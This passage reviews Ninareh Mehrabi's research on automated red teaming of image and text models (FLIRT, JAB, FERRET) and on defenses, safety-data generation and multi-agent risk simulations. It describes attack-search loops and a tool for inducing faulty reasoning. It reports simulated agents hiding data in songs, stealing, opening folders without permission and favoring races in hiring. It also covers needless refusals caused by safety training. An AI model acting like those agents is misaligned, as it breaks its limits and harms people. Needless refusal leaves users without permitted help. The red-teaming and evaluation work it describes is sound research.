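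Counting different successful prompts changes the ranking. On Stable Diffusion v1-4, scoring produced about 571 different prompts per 1,000, so at most about 571 different prompts succeeded. The combined rule produced 973 different prompts per 1,000 and failed 303 times, so at least 670 different prompts succeeded. On the version with medium protection, where scoring had its highest success rate, it produced at most 308 different successes, compared with at least 514 for the combined rule and roughly 230 for the method of Perez and colleagues. These bounds assume that the unique share counts each wording once. A developer who wants to find many faults would probably do better with the combined rule, although the paper presents scoring as the most effective one. Giving weight to diversity also reduced repetition, but made the attacks somewhat less effective.

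### How far to trust the scores

The same classifiers guide FLIRT's search and score its results. If a classifier labels red paint as blood, the search will favor prompts about red paint, and every resulting picture will count as a success. Perez and colleagues' method also uses these classifiers to choose its examples, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the success rates themselves, but FLIRT has many more chances to benefit from a classifier's mistake.

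Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the classifiers could affect the outcome. To test this, they randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' labels. Scoring still did best, at 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6%, compared with 93.2% for the same seeds without added noise. The check is useful, but it covers only random errors, which the search can't exploit because they favor no particular kind of prompt. It doesn't show what happens when a classifier makes the same mistake every time.

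FLIRT's results also depend on the seeds, and so partly on the skill of the people who choose them. On the most protected version, the rate for first in, first out had a standard deviation of 21.4 points across the three seed sets, so its lead over scoring there is weak evidence that it works better. On Stable Diffusion v1-4, scoring reached 93.2% with detailed seeds and 69.5% with shorter versions of the same seeds.

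Two other checks are more encouraging, though the same classifiers graded both. When the team turned on Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which blocks images that resemble a list of unsafe topics, scoring still reached 86.3% on v1-4. Of the prompts that succeeded against v1-4, 54.7% also worked on the most protected version, which means many of them did not depend on a quirk of one model.

### A definition of harm from AI ethics

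Mehrabi and colleagues present FLIRT as work on the "safety and robustness" of generative models, but their definition of an unsafe image comes from AI ethics. They define it as one that "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". The wording is from a 2021 paper by Gebru and colleagues, who proposed that dataset makers publish a datasheet answering a list of standard questions about each dataset. The Q16 classifier, which automatically tests generated images, is named after question 16 on that list.

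The FLIRT paper cites Mehrabi's work on toxicity triggers as an earlier attempt to automate red teaming, but it cites none of her fairness papers. Its categories of unsafe content include hate and harassment, so it covers some representational harm. But the classifiers evaluate one image at a time, so they would not flag a generator that drew every doctor as a man, because no single picture of a male doctor is offensive.

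### Amazon's use of FLIRT

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, a technical report by Amazon (2025), describes an adapted version of FLIRT that the company used on its own products. Nova models produce text, images and video. Human testers supplied seed prompts for each of Amazon's dimensions of responsible AI, which list fairness and safety separately. A dedicated red model wrote further prompts, and the successful ones went into the next round.

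The adaptation covers more than the original experiments did. Amazon used it to test several languages, multi-turn conversations, and several kinds of input and output. Amazon also used it to check for refusals of harmless requests. The original FLIRT measure can't detect these, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result.

Amazon used FLIRT as one part of a larger red-teaming program. Its staff developed more than 300 attack techniques, and ActiveFence, one of several outside firms, wrote over 9,700 test prompts. Amazon gives no success rates for FLIRT, so readers cannot tell how many faults it found that people had missed. Amazon's use is evidence that the method is practical at scale, but it is not an independent endorsement because Amazon developed the method.

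### FLIRT as a baseline

Other researchers mostly use FLIRT as a baseline, an established method to compare new ones against. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on text models. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) and *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested it on image generators. Mehrabi also used it as a baseline for her later method, FERRET.

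| Newer method | Target | FLIRT | Newer method's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTPE (Li) | Average of seven text models | 47% | 67% |
| RPG-RT (Cao) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.9% | 97.9% |
| RPG-RT (Cao) | Stable Diffusion 3 | 36.1% | 97.3% |
| RPG-RT (Cao) | DALL-E 3 | 0% | 31.3% |
| AdvPIE (Ma) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 50.1% | 57.8% |
| FERRET (Mehrabi) | Llama Maverick | 12.8% | 21.7% |
| FERRET (Mehrabi) | Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 15.3% |
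| FERRET (Mehrabi) | GPT-4o | 12.1% | 18.7% |

The rates aren't comparable between studies, which used different judges and definitions of harmful content. Each comparison also comes from the team that designed the newer method. Still, FLIRT scored lower than the newer method in every comparison in the table, and it had no success against DALL-E 3, a commercial service, in a small test with ten starting prompts. The gap was sometimes smaller. Against GuardT2I, one of the defenses that Cao and colleagues tested, FLIRT came second of seven methods, with 25.7% compared with 32.5% for their own.

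FLIRT's four rules ranked differently on newer text models. Li and colleagues measured average rates of 47% for first in, first out, 45% for scoring and 32% for each of the other two. Scoring also produced the most varied prompts, whereas in the original image tests it was among the most repetitive. This difference in variety may be partly because Li and colleagues measured how similar the prompts were, while the original table showed the number of unique prompts. The targets and the red model were also different.

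Ma and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a success rate depends on which system judges the images. They adjusted FLIRT's scoring rule to match their own, counting an attempt as successful if the prompt passed a text filter and at least one of three images was harmful. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLIRT's success rate was 50.1% when judged by the language model Gemma, 43.4% by LLaVA Guard and 1.3% by Google's SafeSearch. The 1.3% is probably too low because SafeSearch covers few kinds of content and is cautious about flagging images.

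Human judgments were much closer to SafeSearch's than to those of the other two. On Flux, another image generator, FLIRT's success rate was 49.3% when measured with Gemma. When three people judged a sample of its prompts and images, at least two of them agreed on a success in only 5.0% of cases, and at least one saw a success in 30.5%. Some of the difference arises because the people judged single images rather than the worst of three. AdvPIE's rate on Flux also fell under human judgment, from 58.7% to 11.0%, so the problem isn't unique to FLIRT.

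The FERRET experiments suggest the same. On Llama Maverick, the automatic judge counted 12.8% of FLIRT's attempts as successful, but trained reviewers counted only 4.8% of a sample of 250. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the human labels support the automatic results, because FERRET still had a higher success rate when both methods were limited to a single turn. However, the reviewers' rate for FERRET was 6%, a difference of three conversations with 250 reviewed for each method. For FERRET's longer conversations, the reviewers' rate was higher than the automatic one, at 27.4% against 21.7%, so the automatic judge evidently undercounts successes in some cases and overcounts them in others.

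Most of FERRET's advantage over FLIRT comes from holding conversations of several turns. With one turn, it reached 13.7% on Llama Maverick, barely above FLIRT, and with three turns it reached 21.7%. FERRET keeps FLIRT's central idea of learning from earlier attempts, and one experiment supports that idea. FERRET's rate was 33.0% when the red model saw only successful examples, 21.7% when it saw a random mix of successes and failures, and 16.2% when it saw only failures.

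### What critics object to

The specific criticisms of FLIRT come from people building replacements. Ma and colleagues object that it relies on overtly harmful seeds, which limits its ability to find prompts that look harmless but produce harmful images. Results in the original paper partly answer this. In one experiment on Stable Diffusion v1-4, scoring exceeded 40% even though none of the seeds produced an unsafe image. With two unsafe seeds it exceeded 90%, so harmful seeds help a great deal but aren't necessary. In the FERRET paper, Mehrabi and colleagues add that FLIRT stops after one prompt and does not combine text with images in its attacks.

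Critics of red teaming have mostly addressed the practice as a whole. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, mostly by companies. They argue that red teaming has no agreed scope or reporting standard, and that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They mention FLIRT in one neutral sentence, as a test of image generators. An appendix table groups the papers on FLIRT and JAB, a related method by Mehrabi, with others that use AI to generate test cases and that study "dissentive" risks, meaning harms whose definition or seriousness people may dispute.

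Feffer and colleagues say they don't rank these categories, but two of their complaints apply to FLIRT. They think researchers give too much attention to disputed harms and too little to undisputed ones, such as leaks of private data. An image that "might otherwise cause anxiety" is clearly a disputed harm. They also warn that efforts to suppress such output have made models refuse harmless requests. Amazon added a check for this fault to its version of the test. Feffer and colleagues ask researchers to report the resources used, the measure of success and the repairs that followed. The FLIRT paper gives the hardware and the measure but reports no repairs. The Nova report mentions repairs in general terms and gives no measurements for FLIRT.

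*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that current efforts concentrate on technical faults in models and neglect the wider practice that red teaming inherited from the military and cybersecurity. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a team at Microsoft likewise says the aim is to imitate real attacks on complete systems. FLIRT as published tests a single model, at most with its built-in filter. It can show that a model produces harmful output, but not whether an attacker would use that weakness or how much damage would follow in a finished product.

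## How has she tried to reduce harmful output and test AI agents?

FLIRT finds prompts that make a model produce harmful output, but it doesn't repair the model. Mehrabi and her colleagues at Amazon also used its feedback loop for defense, by having a language model write protective instructions instead of attacks. They call these instructions beliefs, and a typical one is "Avoid hateful comments." Belief augmentation means adding a belief to a model's input, usually at the front. It needs no retraining and, unlike the 2022 masking defense, no access to the model's internal workings.

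### Instructions against bias

*BELIEVE* (Bauer, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to bias. A small language model generates a new belief from four sample beliefs. The system attaches the new belief to test prompts that mention particular groups, a target model responds, and a sentiment classifier labels the responses. The belief's score is the share of responses labeled neutral, and FLIRT's scoring rule determines whether the belief is added to the examples. After 100 rounds, the researchers pick two beliefs that score well and make sense, then test both on further prompts before choosing one.

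The results on BOLD, a collection of 24,000 prompts for measuring bias, were mixed. On OPT-IML, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the generated beliefs cut the share of responses with negative sentiment from 11.7% to 9.2% for gender and from 18.3% to 13.9% for political ideology. For race, the share rose from 13.8% to 24.0%. This may be because the scoring rule rewards neutral text but doesn't penalize negative text. Neutral responses about race increased from 28.2% to 35.0%, while positive ones decreased. On AlexaTM, a larger Amazon model, beliefs tuned on GPT-Neo reduced negative sentiment in all three categories. The team found no improvement for religion.

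Because these percentages pool all the groups in a category, they show how much negative text a model produces about women and men together, but not whether it treats one group worse.

Bauer and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for lists of famous people in 30 professions. When they added an instruction to promote equality and diversity, annotators found the list more inclusive by race in 83.3% of cases and by gender in 46.7%, and most of the remaining pairs were ties. However, the instruction nearly repeats one of the handwritten examples that start the loop, so the result is better evidence for belief augmentation than for writing beliefs automatically. Some of the automatic beliefs were strange, such as a final belief for race that was a request for "any additional information you think will be helpful to users". The team recommends that a person check the generated beliefs.

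### Attack and defense in one loop

BELIEVE tests its beliefs on a fixed set of prompts, so a belief that does well there may fail against a new attack. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *JAB*, built on an early draft of BELIEVE and added a live opponent. One round works as follows:

1. The red model writes an attack from its list of examples, and a belief generator writes a belief from its own list.
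2. The target model answers the attack twice, once with the best belief so far in front of it and once without. Perspective API rates the toxicity of both replies, which gives the attack its score.
3. The target model answers a set of attacks with the new belief in front of them, which gives the belief its score.
4. The system rescores the beliefs already in the list, because the set of attacks has changed.
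5. FLIRT's scoring rule decides whether the new attack and the new belief enter their lists.

The score for an attack a is:

Attack score = T(b\* + a) + λ₁T(a)

Here T is the toxicity of the target's reply, b\* is the best belief so far, and λ₁ is a weight that the team set to 1. For example, if a reply has a toxicity of 0.3 with the belief and 0.8 without it, the attack scores 1.1. Without the second term, an attack that the current belief blocks would score almost nothing, even if it worked very well on an unprotected model.

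The score for a belief b is:

Belief score = average of 1 − T(b + a) over all attacks so far

If three replies have toxicities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the belief's score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.7. Scoring takes more computation each round, and by round 100 each belief must be tested against 104 attacks, including the four seeds. To reduce the computation, the team tried a partial version that adds the average over the seeds to the result for the newest attack. This version gives the newest attack as much weight as all four seeds together and ignores the attacks in between.

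After 100 rounds, the team put the best belief in front of every input and ran two tests. In the live test, a red model with new seeds attacked the target 1,000 times. The fixed test used RealToxicityPrompts, the collection from the 2022 chatbot study. The table gives the share of toxic replies.

| Test and target | No belief | BELIEVE | JAB, partial | JAB, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, GPT-Neo | 46.2% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
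| Live, Falcon Instruct | 15.1% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Fixed, GPT-Neo | 3.5% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed, Falcon Instruct | 3.8% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.7% |

Simply giving the model a belief accounts for most of the reduction in toxic replies under live attack. BELIEVE alone cut GPT-Neo's rate of toxic replies from 46.2% to 1.5%, and full JAB lowered it by only another 1.4 percentage points.

JAB's beliefs also reduce toxic replies to unfamiliar prompts, but by much less. The full version cut toxic replies by 99.8% and 89% in the live test, and by 43% and 29% in the fixed one. The live test closely resembles the tuning because it uses the same attacking model and procedure, with different seeds. The best evidence for tuning against an opponent is GPT-Neo's result on the fixed prompts, where JAB improved the model even though BELIEVE made it worse. On Falcon, though, the partial version beat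 the full one, so testing beliefs on more attacks does not reliably help.

As in FLIRT, the same classifier guided the search and graded the results, in this case Perspective API. The team did not measure whether the replies remained useful, and a model can avoid toxicity by saying very little. Both target models are also old and small.

### From instructions to training data

A belief affects the model only while it is in the prompt. Developers can train safer behavior into the model itself, but they need suitable examples. Mehrabi's other papers on detoxification include *MICo* (Siegelmann, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024), which draws on biological inhibition to prevent toxic text, and *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2024), which presents a training method that lowered Llama-7B's toxicity score from 0.315 to 0.259.

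Because human-written examples are expensive, developers often have a language model write them. In Self-Instruct, a common method, developers give the model a few sample requests and it writes more like them. The model does this without access to the whole dataset, so it may write hundreds of requests about violence and none about privacy. *Data Advisor* (Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) added a step to identify such gaps.

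An adviser model keeps a short summary of the safety issues in the dataset. In each round it identifies a missing issue, and a generator writes harmful requests about it. If the summary lists self-harm, violence and illegal activity, the adviser might identify cyberbullying as missing, and the generator might write a request for ways to spread rumors about someone online. A separate, safety-trained model writes a safe answer to each request, and the adviser updates its summary.

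The team generated 10,000 examples with each method, mixed them with 9,000 ordinary instructions, and trained three 7-billion-parameter models with no earlier safety training. On CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 51.6 points with Data Advisor and 41.5 with Self-Instruct. On 700 questions from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, it rose by 31.3 and 26.7 points. As with JAB, most of the gain came from the basic approach, and the search for gaps added 10.1 and 4.6 points. Models trained with Data Advisor also scored 1.6 points higher than those trained with Self-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

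The adviser produced a new issue only 75% of the time. Some of its ideas were valuable, such as the case of an employer who wants a hiring algorithm to screen out certain demographic groups. Others were odd, such as "Conceptual Discombobulation", for which the generator produced a question about how to challenge the founding principles of a philosophical belief. Training a model to turn down such requests could make it refuse legitimate questions, and MMLU would not detect that.

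Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, did test for needless refusals. They wanted to train models to reason through written safety policies before answering, which requires examples that include the reasoning. Their method, AIDSAFE, produces these through a discussion among agents, all of them copies of the language model Mixtral 8x22B:

1. One agent lists what the user may want, separating harmless intentions from harmful ones.
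2. An agent drafts reasoning and a reply that follow five policies. Four cover hate and violence, fraud, physical harm and illegal activity, and one requires the reply to be helpful and respectful.
3. Two agents take turns correcting and extending the draft until they agree or reach a set limit.
4. A refiner removes reasoning that is repetitive, deceptive or contrary to the policies.

The team made 5,000 examples from harmful prompts and 5,000 from general ones, and used 9,000 of them to train two models from 2023 and 2024. The table compares the models before this training ("before") with ordinary safety training, which uses safe replies without reasoning, and with AIDSAFE. Higher scores are better in every row.

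| Test | Mistral-7B: before | Ordinary | AIDSAFE | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Ordinary | AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, BeaverTails | 76.0% | 79.6% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe replies, real user prompts | 31.0% | 33.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| Safe replies, jailbreaks | 51.1% | 67.0% | 94.0% | 72.8% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 98.8% | 87.6% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
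| Correct answers, part of MMLU | 35.4% | 31.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 60.5% |

Mistral did well, resisting 94% of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) even though its training included none. Qwen was already safe on ordinary prompts, so it gained mainly on jailbreaks, and it lost 15 points on MMLU. Kumarage and colleagues describe the loss of utility as acceptable, but that is hard to agree with for Qwen. Ordinary training lowered its score even more, so the retraining itself may be at fault, rather than the AIDSAFE examples. Amazon Science's *Multiagent AI for generating chain-of-thought training data* reports an average benchmark gain of 29%, which doesn't show Qwen's loss.

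The discussion among agents seems to matter less for safety than for avoiding needless refusals. When the team trained models on reasoning written by a single model, the trained models were about as safe but refused many more harmless requests.

AIDSAFE also reuses belief augmentation to produce bad examples, because some training methods need pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject. After the AIDSAFE training, Mistral gave good answers almost every time, so the team had few bad ones to use. They built an "ear-whisperer", a model that runs a loop like JAB's for 100 rounds but searches for beliefs that lead the target into faulty reasoning. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse this tool and that it works less well on models with strong safety training.

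### Testing agents in simulated societies

An AI agent can do harm while planning, using tools or interacting with other agents, even if its final reply looks fine. Mehrabi's next testing method, presented in *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025), therefore evaluates an agent's reasoning, actions and interactions as well as its reply.

The simulation contains 100 agents of eight types, such as science, finance and music agents, which share 32 tools. All of them run on the target model. Each round selects one or more agents, and four other components control what happens:

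- **The scenario writer**, or "kaleidoscope", invents a task that the agents can carry out with their tools but that tempts them to behave badly.
- **The orchestrator** decides which agent acts next and gives it a belief or an emotional state, such as anger.
- **The judges**, several language models, rate each agent from −2 (catastrophic harm) to 2 (great benefit to others). The lowest rating counts.
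- **The insight gatherer** summarizes each agent's weaknesses so that the scenario writer can target them in later rounds.

In one scenario, five agents work on a secret AI project while competing with a rival organization. A science agent proposes investigating prohibited compounds, and a music agent offers to hide research data in songs. A classifier that checked only the final answer could miss both plans.

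Two of the three versions of the scenario writer's instructions include four sample scenarios. One is about racial discrimination in hiring, where an agent interviewing job candidates must favor certain racial backgrounds. The others involve opening a folder without permission, stealing from another agent, and using forbidden material in research.

The team tested four models from 2023 to 2025, running 100 rounds for each combination of target, scenario writer and strategy. The three strategies differed in how much information the scenario writer received about earlier scenarios. The table gives the lowest and highest share of unsafe ratings across the strategies.

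| Target model | Scenarios by Nova Lite | Scenarios by DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3–8.1% | 3.9–7.4% |
| Nova Pro | 14.5–18.5% | 35.6–65.3% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 54.3–60.4% | 77.7–98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.1–66.6% | 17.2–65.4% |

These figures alone cannot rank the models, because each was tested on different scenarios. A model may have a low share of unsafe ratings because it is safe or because the scenario writer failed to find its weak points. The team says the ranking was the same with both scenario writers, but only Claude 3.5, in first place, kept its position. When the writer saw past scenarios and their scores, Claude 3.7 had the most unsafe ratings of the four models with Nova Lite as the writer (66.6%) and the second fewest with DeepSeek R1 (17.2%). Testing every model on the same scenarios would allow a fairer comparison.

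The orchestrator also affects what the test measures. It is instructed to generate beliefs likely to make an agent act unethically, and the agent receives the result as a command. A high share of unsafe ratings therefore shows that a model acts unsafely under pressure, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

The team also reports that scenarios with several agents always exposed more faults than scenarios with one. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, which counts a scenario as unsafe if any agent in it is rated unsafe. If each of three agents independently had a 20% chance of an unsafe rating, the scenario would fail 49% of the time even if the agents had no effect on each other. To check the judges, one of the paper's authors rated 156 agents by hand and agreed with 90.7% of the judges' decisions. This agreement is encouraging, though an outside rater would have been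 better.

### The risk evaluation of Nova Premier

Amazon apparently used this simulation, or one very like it, to evaluate a commercial model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) examined what was then the company's most capable model for three severe risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Amazon's safety framework sets a threshold for each risk and requires extra safeguards or a pause in deployment if a model crosses one. The team concluded that Nova Premier stayed below all three thresholds and was safe to release.

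For the third risk, the team ran simulations in which a red-teaming agent wrote scenarios for groups of agents and several models judged the agents' behavior. The judges rated Nova Premier's agents unsafe 32.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Nova Pro. The team reviewed the behavior and found that none of it crossed a threshold. Krishna and colleagues don't name the method, but their two figures for Nova Pro, 17.4% of agents and 33% of scenarios, exactly match a set of results from Kaleidoscopic Teaming in which Nova Lite wrote the scenarios. When DeepSeek R1 wrote them using the same strategy, the rate for Nova Pro's agents was 45.3% instead of 17.4%, so a different scenario writer might have found more faults in Nova Premier too.

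Two outside groups reviewed parts of the evaluation and gave qualified support. Nemesys Insights, which assessed the weapons risk, based its judgment on a limited, exploratory study of 120 prompts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that Nova Premier could not automate AI research. It noted that content filters were active during the simulations and recommended repeating some tests without them, in case the model had abilities it did not show.

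*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) assessed a newer model for the same three risks and again found it below the thresholds. Mehrabi, by then at Meta, was not a co-author. This time Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants, which found that the model gave meaningful help in one of the four weapons areas. Amazon added safeguards in that area.
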